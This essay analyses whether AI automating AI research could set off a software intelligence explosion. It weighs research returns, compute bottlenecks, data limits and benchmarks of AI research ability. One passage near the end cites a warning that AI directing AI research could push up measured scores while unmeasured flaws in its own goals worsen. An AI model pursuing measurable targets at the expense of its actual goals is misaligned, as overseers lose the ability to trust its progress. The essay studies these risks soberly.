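For the first few years, the starting speed matters as much as the exponents. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this point in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which considers what would happen if AI took over all the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. In one of their cases the loop fades, with each doubling of efficiency taking 35% longer than the last. But the first doubling takes only a month because so many AI researchers are at work, so efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in ten months. They compare this, very roughly, with what the leading companies now gain in a year from better software, more chips and more spending combined.

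### Why the formula reaches infinity

The 93-month figure comes from the equation, which holds λ and β constant. Each doubling is therefore shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. By month 87 of the formula, efficiency doubles about every three weeks, and soon afterwards every day, then every minute. No real system can keep accelerating like this. As algorithms approach the best that the chips allow, the remaining ideas become scarcer, β overtakes λ, and the curve flattens.

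World population is a precedent. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which gives the same kind of curve. The 1960 model that predicted an infinite population by 2026 relied on this pattern. It failed because people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so better technology no longer increased the population at the old rate.

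Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suggest in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it met physical limits. This includes gains from better chips and more chip factories as well as better software. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, and in the worked example the 66th would take about an hour. Nobody can design, train and test a new model in an hour, so the acceleration would probably stop long before effective compute reached those limits.

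Ord's analysis starts from the fact that AI systems improve in rounds, whereas Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous. He calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that it determines whether improvement can become infinite in a finite time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, no matter how steeply the gains grow from round to round.

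To reach infinity in a finite time, the rounds have to get shorter fast enough that their total length is finite. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips that they are improving. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, the formula reaches infinity at the end of the fourth year. But if the rounds took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum would grow without limit, and the formula would not reach infinity in any finite time. The gain per round matters surprisingly little, because a fixed gain is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough.

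Ord considers it highly unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the pretraining of a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but without changes to the model this would soon stop helping. Ord finds it more plausible that the rounds get shorter as AI takes over the work, and the growth rate climbs from a human pace to a machine pace. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth would settle into a very fast exponential, then flatten out at some much higher level.

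A steepening graph therefore doesn't prove that growth will reach infinity. Something that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would eventually outgrow any exponential if the pattern continued, but it would still be finite on every date. Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of METR's time horizon, which would be infinite for an AI that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses, even though that AI might still be worse than people at learning something new.

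Ord also points out that RSI could be dangerous without any lasting acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and the speedup grew no further, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### How fast the returns diminish

To find out whether λ exceeds β, researchers compare the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. If efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage, then effort must have grown just enough to offset the growth in difficulty. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of L then equals β times the growth rate of A, so λ ÷ β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Forethought describes this ratio as the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if the ratio is above one.

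Forethought explains the threshold with imaginary AI workers who write papers. The example starts with one AI, which writes one paper a month, and every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AIs that fit on the chips. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that the first doubling takes 2 papers, the next 6 and the next 18. The work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. If ideas still get harder to find but the work grows more slowly, from 2 papers to 3 to 4.5, the workforce grows faster than the work, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months.

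The sceptics' best historical evidence looks different when measured by the same ratio. Bloom and others found that chip research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, far above the threshold of one. Forethought quotes similar figures from earlier work by Davidson, about seven for computing hardware in general and five for the graphics processors used in AI, but warns that these may be somewhat too high.

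So chip research became much harder, but by this measure it would still have accelerated if chips had been able to do the research. Engineers did it instead, and their number grew only as fast as companies could train and hire them. Bloom's findings show that progress slows if the workforce stays the same size, but they don't show that it would slow if the workforce grew as fast as the technology improved, as it does in the rationalists' argument.

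For software, the estimates are closer to the threshold. Forethought relies mainly on work at Epoch AI by Ege Erdil and others, who compared gains in algorithmic efficiency with the number of researchers in each field. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for reducing the data that game-playing AI needs to learn, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, the field most like modern AI, where the estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Cunningham and colleagues cite both Erdil and Forethought for the narrower conclusion that software progress does not accelerate without an additional feedback loop. The two readings are compatible because a fixed number of human researchers would run into diminishing returns in all of these fields.

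Forethought then adjusts the estimate for image recognition. It allows up to a doubling for improvements made after training, which multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps another doubling for entirely new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers made all the historical progress while their computing power for experiments was growing, and some of that progress may have depended on the growth. Forethought therefore lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

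It concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is "at least decently likely" if AI can do all the research and people do not intervene. That seems fair as a guess, but the data support it only weakly. The adjustments in both directions are larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold, and none of them is based on measurement. The number of researchers is also a poor measure of research effort if their average ability has changed. The estimates do rule out the common assumption that diminishing returns alone make an explosion impossible.

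### How strong the loop is today

Forethought's estimate applies after full automation. In 2026 people still do much of the work, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds less than 1% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this weaker loop using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The exponents in Jones's equation are elasticities.

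Better algorithms affect the rate of discovery in two ways. They change how hard further improvements are to find, and they make models more capable, which helps with the search. To find the strength of a loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it, and where several loops run in parallel they add the results. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in efficiency ends up raising the rate of discovery by more than 1%. In the simple model this is (1 − β) + λ > 1, which is the same as λ > β. For use with real data they rearrange the condition into three factors:

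returns to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They again measure the returns to research by the ratio λ ÷ β, which they set at 1 because they take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year and staff and chip numbers to have grown at about the same pace. To estimate how much capability efficiency adds, they use Epoch AI's data on computing power and ECI scores, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient then raises a model's score by 6.5 points, so each ECI point requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. With returns of 1, finding the next 15% takes 15% more effort. A new model must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% for each ECI point it gains, or progress slows.

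Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the gain per point, so they make a rough estimate from Claude's recent history. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster, and an influential study published that July found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a survey in which its engineers put the gain from using Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). On this estimate the loop has a little over half the strength it would need.

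The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Research also depends on computing power as well as labour, so speeding up people's tasks raises research output by a smaller factor. Both corrections would make the loop weaker.

The 15% is just as uncertain, and it could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress of 1.5 times a year for pretraining small models, 2.5 times for pretraining the largest ones, and ten times for everything that goes into a model. If only that input changes in their formula, the threshold is about 42%, 18% and 7%, respectively. At 7%, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort may also have been growing much faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted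 to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort has grown that much while algorithms improve at the old rate, the returns are below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-4 did, while GPT-2 helped them hardly more than GPT-1. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest value could be much higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of them would have been worth about 19%. This possibility is the best reason not to be reassured by the headline result, and in their paper of 15 September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues explicitly decline to rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

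Their calculation also leaves out the revenue from more capable models, which buys more chips and data to make the next models more capable still. This loop is slower, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is already operating inside AI companies. When they include it in the model, its strength adds to the research loop's, so the two together can pass the threshold even when neither does alone.

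### Why the estimates differ

Forethought and Cunningham and colleagues seem to disagree because they are describing different stages of automation. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and had enough computing power for experiments, a 1% gain in efficiency would add about 1% to research effort, so the last two factors in the condition would multiply to 1. At present, using the fourfold estimate, they multiply to about 0.56. The returns of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues assume would put a fully automated loop exactly on the threshold, and are well within Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2. The loop could therefore easily be too weak now but strong enough once AI does all the research.

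Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about the pace of innovation, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His accompanying chart refers to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that the loop needs to be less than twice as strong. If their other inputs stay the same, Naam's range corresponds to a gain of 1.5% to 3% per ECI point. AI would then have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025.

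That is a defensible reading of the evidence. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gains from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times, and people tend to overestimate such gains. But Naam's figure is less independent than it sounds, because the difference between "less than twice" and "five to ten times" depends mostly on how far one believes Anthropic's engineers. Better measurement of research inside a single company could change the figure substantially. Naam asks for better data and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

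*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes an analysis of spending data by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas from November 2026. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

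Anyone who accepts Jones's equation, including those who predict an explosion, would expect the price per unit of progress to rise. The rise shows that β is positive. But the price of progress in a period when people did most of the research cannot establish whether β is larger than λ, just as the cost of chip research could not. The finding does count against forecasts in which AI makes progress cheap as well as fast. If each step keeps getting more expensive, the companies must keep raising money to maintain the pace until the feedback loop can sustain itself.

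Sceptics disagree about whether progress is already speeding up. Naam, as Smith summarises him, sees no sign of acceleration yet, whereas Garicano and Imas accept that there has been some. METR attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. But the speed of progress is a poor guide to the strength of the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a threshold much like that of Cunningham and colleagues and expresses it as a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease. The number measures how much each gain in ability adds to later research, relative to how much harder it makes the next gain. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one, as the neutrons did in Fermi's reactor, and die away if it is below one.

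In Burtsev's basic model, a company that buys more chips or hires more people moves faster without changing its reproduction number. It can make rapid progress while the number is below one, and the number can rise above one without a visible change of pace. The length of a development cycle limits how fast the gains can multiply. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain in ability can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many researchers the company adds. Burtsev expects the number to fall again as the remaining ideas get harder, so a period of amplification may be temporary.

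Looking at one company at a time can also mislead. AI companies read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use some of the same tools, so an improvement at one raises productivity at the others. Burtsev shows that the industry as a whole can be above the threshold even when each company is below it.

Ord adds that near the threshold, very small differences in the loop lead to completely different futures, while measurements of AI ability are rough. In the worked example, the loop heading for infinity completes its second doubling after 22 months, and the fading one after 26.

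## Whether computing power, data or judgement would hold the loop back

In the form used for AI, Jones's equation has only two inputs, existing technology and researchers. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments and 1,000 researchers, so each researcher can use 100 chips at a time. If a million AI researchers replace them and the company buys no more chips, each gets a tenth of a chip. They may have far more ideas than the original 1,000 but learn little more about which ones work. This is the bottleneck objection, and it also applies to data and human judgement.

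### What unlimited thinking is worth

If a project needs 80 hours of thinking and 20 hours of waiting for experiments, researchers who think ten times faster finish it in 28 hours instead of 100, which makes them about 3.6 times as productive. If they think a hundred times faster, they need 20.8 hours. Even with infinitely fast thinking they need 20, so they can gain at most a fivefold speedup. The first tenfold improvement in thinking speed gives them most of that gain.

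This arithmetic assumes that they keep running the same experiments. If thinking cost almost nothing, they would probably reorganise the work and spend much longer deciding what to test. How much that would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, computing power and thinking are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research needs both. At zero they work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

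When the inputs are complements, even unlimited thinking can speed research up only so far. In the formula economists normally use, the limit is (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)) times the original pace, where γ (gamma) is the starting weight of computing power in research. In the 100-hour project, γ is 0.2 and σ is 0.5. The table gives the limit when the two inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | Greatest possible speedup from thinking alone |
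|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Small changes in σ therefore matter a great deal, but for years nobody had estimated it for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI using 0.7 instead, a figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch considered this low enough to make an explosion driven by software alone fizzle out. But factories are a poor guide to AI research, and a limit on the speedup need not be low. The Forethought article calculates that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, so that a decade of progress would take four months.

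### What the companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using a lot more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and measured how much computing power per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When its relative price fell by 1%, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that a shortage of chips would not hold the loop back.

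Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. A technique that works on a tiny network may fail on a huge one, so they measured how many nearly full-size experiments a company could run by dividing its computing power for research by its computing power for training. Although chips got cheaper, frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies did not respond by relying more on people and less on experiments. The second model's estimate of σ was −0.10, which the theory does not allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

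The two results have opposite implications. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio differed by the same factor for every company and year. But a fixed ratio also means that the number of full-size experiments never changes, and this number is one of the two inputs in the second model. They acknowledge in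 a footnote that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate is fragile too. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but in one check, calculating computing prices differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

Parker Whitfill later argued, with Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that more statistics of this kind would not help much. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the returns to research in computer vision, game-playing AI and language models. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues used these figures in one of their more dramatic calculations, in which AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half if returns stay at that level after full automation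 and nothing else gets in the way.

Computing power might well hold the loop back, however. In their appendix, Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing. If σ is exactly 1, only the remaining third of research effort grows with the number of AI researchers. The returns then fall to a third of their former value, and all the estimates drop below the threshold. So the same data can support an explosion or rule one out, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well.

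Ho and Whitfill therefore proposed measuring it by experiment. A company could randomly assign computing budgets to its researchers and compare how much they discover. It could also test how often algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. They admit the second test would be hard to do at full scale, because it takes enough computing power to train a frontier model.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, were still asking AI companies to give teams random amounts of labour and computing power. To save money, they suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. An even cheaper option they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

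*RSIGym* (2026) provides a test environment for the version with agents. It charges an AI agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops the agent when the money runs out. An experimenter can vary only the budget and see how the results change, which could show how much agents depend on computing power for the tasks in the environment. It is less clear whether the answer carries over to a frontier company. As METR (2026) points out, agents may find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily.

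### Getting more out of each experiment

Proponents of a fast loop reply that automated researchers would waste less computing power than people do. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what abundant AI labour could do with limited computing power. They suggested it could catch subtle bugs before they ruin a run, stop unpromising experiments early, and favour improvements that need no large experiments, such as better software around an existing model. Their guesses for the overall speedup ranged from 2 to 20 times, and they stressed how unsure they were. The interviewees run such experiments for a living, so their guesses are some evidence, but even the highest is far below what one might expect from a million extra researchers.

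The value of choosing experiments well can at least be tested. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, gives an AI model 40 hours on one chip and lets it decide which experiments to run.

Smaller experiments are another possible way around a limit on computing power. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and that more research could improve these methods. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, a company can do a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their second model, but show that a fixed multiplier doesn't affect whether progress explodes. A company that can always extrapolate from a thousandth of full size gets a head start and then runs into the same limit. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to avoid it, so that experiments could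 keep shrinking relative to full-size runs.

One reply is that an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for training also halves the computing power needed for experiments, so a company with the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow together, σ no longer matters, and the test is again whether λ exceeds β. This would largely answer the objection if a researcher could learn as much from an experiment that used half the computing power. But if the company uses its better algorithms to train a stronger model on all its chips, and experiments have to match the scale of that training run, it can run no more of them than before. So this reply also depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

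### Data and judgement

More efficient algorithms do not help a model that has no data left to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a model that is better than they are. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent algorithmic progress has come from better data. If he is right, better algorithms have contributed less than the efficiency figures suggest, and a loop that improves algorithms alone would be weaker.

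In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got round the shortage of data by having models attempt problems and training them on the attempts that pass an automatic check. Chan and colleagues think this method suits AI research, since an agent can make a change and see whether it speeds up training. They expect it to work less well in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow, noisy or expensive. A data shortage might therefore do little to slow AI research while holding back the abilities that most people would care about.

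Judgement could be the scarce input instead. If people still have to choose the experiments, and that takes up a fifth of the work, the arithmetic is the same as for waiting. Lambert (2026) takes a similar view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He fully expects AI to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together, which will make experiments much easier, but he doubts this will make the models dramatically different in nature. On his account, good ideas will become more valuable because everything else will be easy to come by.

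That may describe the next few years well, but it is an argument against a later explosion only if we also assume that AI will stay poor at having ideas. Each time AI takes over more of the work humans still do, the limit on the speedup rises, from five times when humans do a fifth of the work to ten times when they do a tenth. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough sets off an explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate.

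### Speedups that stall

A loop can also start well and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen, which they call a growth spurt. Training a model involves many algorithms, and AI may be good at improving only some of them. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing power, divided equally between two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the computing power the second process needs three times in a row reduces the total to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. Overall efficiency rises by 33%, then 20%, then 11%. It can never reach double its original level, however much AI improves the second process, because the first still needs 50 units.

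Some algorithms also have a ceiling. If the low-level programs that do a chip's arithmetic already use half its capacity, improving them can at most double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing a change takes few resources, as when making a finished model run faster, and less where testing takes many, as with a new network design. If a company's algorithms improved at a rising rate for a year, it could mistake a temporary spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion. To tell the two apart, it would have to look at which algorithms were improving.

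The other kind of stall would affect only broad capabilities. The loop needs only narrow ones, so in principle it could continue if AI got better at nothing except improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues work out a separate condition for broad capabilities to accelerate, which depends partly on whether each gain in efficiency benefits them more or less as algorithms improve. If the benefit shrinks, perhaps because data on practical work are scarce, broad capabilities may not accelerate even though algorithmic progress does. AI would then become extraordinarily good at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but improve much more slowly at messier work.

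Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they don't treat the barrier as permanent. An AI working only to improve its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Whether AI can check its own research is central to an argument the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made in November 2026. Patel had been fairly sceptical, and earlier that year would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks AI will match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030.

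AI's progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. In a passage that Smith quotes, Patel attributes this progress to answers that a computer can check and thousands of rounds of practice, and he argues that AI research has the same properties.

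Ord had objected to reading too much into the mathematical results. He wrote that although AI was starting to automate proof, there was very little evidence that it could ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof that teaches them nothing is a disappointment, whereas an AI company is happy to use a training recipe that nobody can explain, as long as it works.

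His main example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that language models still use. Patel reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism. An AI that tried combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner. Discoveries always look easier in hindsight, but the transformer is a good example of one that didn't require a new theory.

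The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking results. A computer can verify a formal proof with little computation, and a correct proof stays correct. A training recipe has to be tested by training a model, and one that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Patel is right that AI research has measurable results, but obtaining one may require a large training run. If experiments must grow along with the largest models, his argument faces the same problem as every other argument for a fast loop, a shortage of computing power.

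Easy measurement can also push research in a bad direction. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a LessWrong commentary on an earlier interview, argues that AI in charge of AI research would by default concentrate on whatever it can measure. The commentary also expects alarmingly fast progress, and warns that a model's scores could improve quickly while problems that nobody measures, such as flaws in the model's actual goals, get worse.

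Naam (2026) raises a different objection in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, arguing that adding AI researchers who work in parallel mostly brings speed. They finish many problems sooner, but on harder problems the benefit of adding more shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. That is roughly 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens, about what one would expect if chips were the limit. These figures don't measure how much OpenAI learned, since the experiments may have been better chosen.

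There are good reasons to think Naam is right about diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research can absorb only as much effort as people or agents know how to divide, coordinate and recombine. Ho and Whitfill make a similar criticism of Jones's equation, which sets no hard limit on how much work can be done at once and so predicts almost instant progress from a large enough workforce. The estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers is therefore a poor guide to how much more they would discover.

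Naam has weaker evidence for the size of the effect. His charts extrapolate from experiments with about a hundred agents to a billion, and he admits that he has less experimental data than he would like. Many people also credit a large swarm of agents with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which was a hard one. Above all, he is describing copies of today's models, whereas Patel and the rationalists expect each generation to be more capable than the last. Smith, who published Naam's post on his own blog, makes this point in his introduction. If models keep improving at the present rate, the limits of swarms may not matter much.

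Patel's forecast for every other field is harder to defend than his forecast for AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. AI that does better research might supply those abilities, and Patel is betting that it will. But his evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a model can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. The work of a lawyer or a hospital manager seldom allows that.

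## What tests show about AI as an AI researcher

Patel's forecast assumes that models will do for AI research what they did for mathematics, and several groups have now tested them on AI research directly. In some tests, a model must write faster code. In others, it must repair a broken experiment or decide which experiment to run next. No test covers everything a researcher does, and only a few address recursion, which requires that a better AI also be better at making the next one.

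### Slower programmers and a faster kernel

The best-known result, now dated, comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

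Sceptics still quote this trial, but it tested early-2025 models on programming rather than research, with people who needed little help with their own code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up covering the winter of 2025–26, and the new data suggest that newer models do speed developers up materially. METR also warns that the method has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. The raw data therefore probably understate the effect. Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once. Someone who finishes three tasks side by side in three hours might record three hours for each, and appear no faster than before.

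People are evidently poor judges of how much AI helps them, so tests that score the finished work are more informative. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. DeepMind used it on a kernel, a low-level program that does a chip's arithmetic, needed for training Gemini. The Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) reports in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by about 1%.

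Training time fell by much less than the kernel's running time because the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training run. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. Gemini helped improve the process that produces Gemini, which is RSI in Ord's broad sense, but finishing training 1% sooner does little to make the next AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements.

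### OpenAI's self-improvement score

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced that family of models in July, included a new measure called the RSI Index. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the new models, scored 57.9%. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so Sol's score doesn't show that OpenAI was 58% of the way to recursive self-improvement. The four component scores that OpenAI lists average about 47% for Sol and 30% for GPT-5.5, so the index must weight them unequally or include something else.

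The components are more useful than the index. OpenAI describes them in its system card (a safety report) for GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship model.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | 50% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% |
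| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a raw pretrained model within five hours on one chip | 38.8% | 50.3% |

Sol gained most on kernels, where a program's output is either right or wrong and its speed can be timed. It did worst on NanoGPT, where the score is the proportion of training time removed. Sol removed about a tenth, while the best human solution removes 72%. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra beat Sol on this test with 14.5%, so small differences probably mean little. In PostTrainBench Lite, a model gets full marks if it matches the finished version its developers released. Sol recovered about half of what professional post-training had achieved.

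GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, compared with 28 for Sol. That is a substantial ability, since these bugs had taken experienced staff a long time, but it is still below the level at which OpenAI would begin to suspect "High" capability in self-improvement under its safety rules. OpenAI also reports progress on NanoGPT, but adds that success with a small model does not show that a model can design and run training at the frontier. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no RSI Index.

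OpenAI has also shown Sol doing a larger job, in a demonstration covered by The Decoder. Sol post-trained Luna, the smallest model in its family, from a rather vague prompt. An OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this. But the instructions covered training settings, the choice of chips and the launch scripts, and a single demonstration doesn't show how much of the method Sol had to work out for itself.

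Finding a better training recipe is harder. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives a coding agent a fixed version of one of ten research projects and four hours on a chip to improve the training algorithm. Agents sometimes succeeded, but not reliably, and whether they tried depended almost entirely on how much reasoning they could do. Huxiu reports that most agents still left the core of the learning algorithm unchanged.

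### Choosing the experiments

A model could be excellent at all this engineering and still waste a company's chips on pointless experiments. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn built *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, to measure research taste separately from programming skill. The model under test plays the Researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher then chooses the next experiment. This repeats until the Researcher has used 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

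The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar, unused task. It provides about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including over a billion in German and only 12 million in Zulu. The Researcher has to choose which 500 million tokens to train a small model on, and in what order, so that the model predicts good text equally well in all nine languages.

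Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks with the same budgets and coding agent as the models, and each task had at least two experts. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the subject before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard, and ran each model six times per task.

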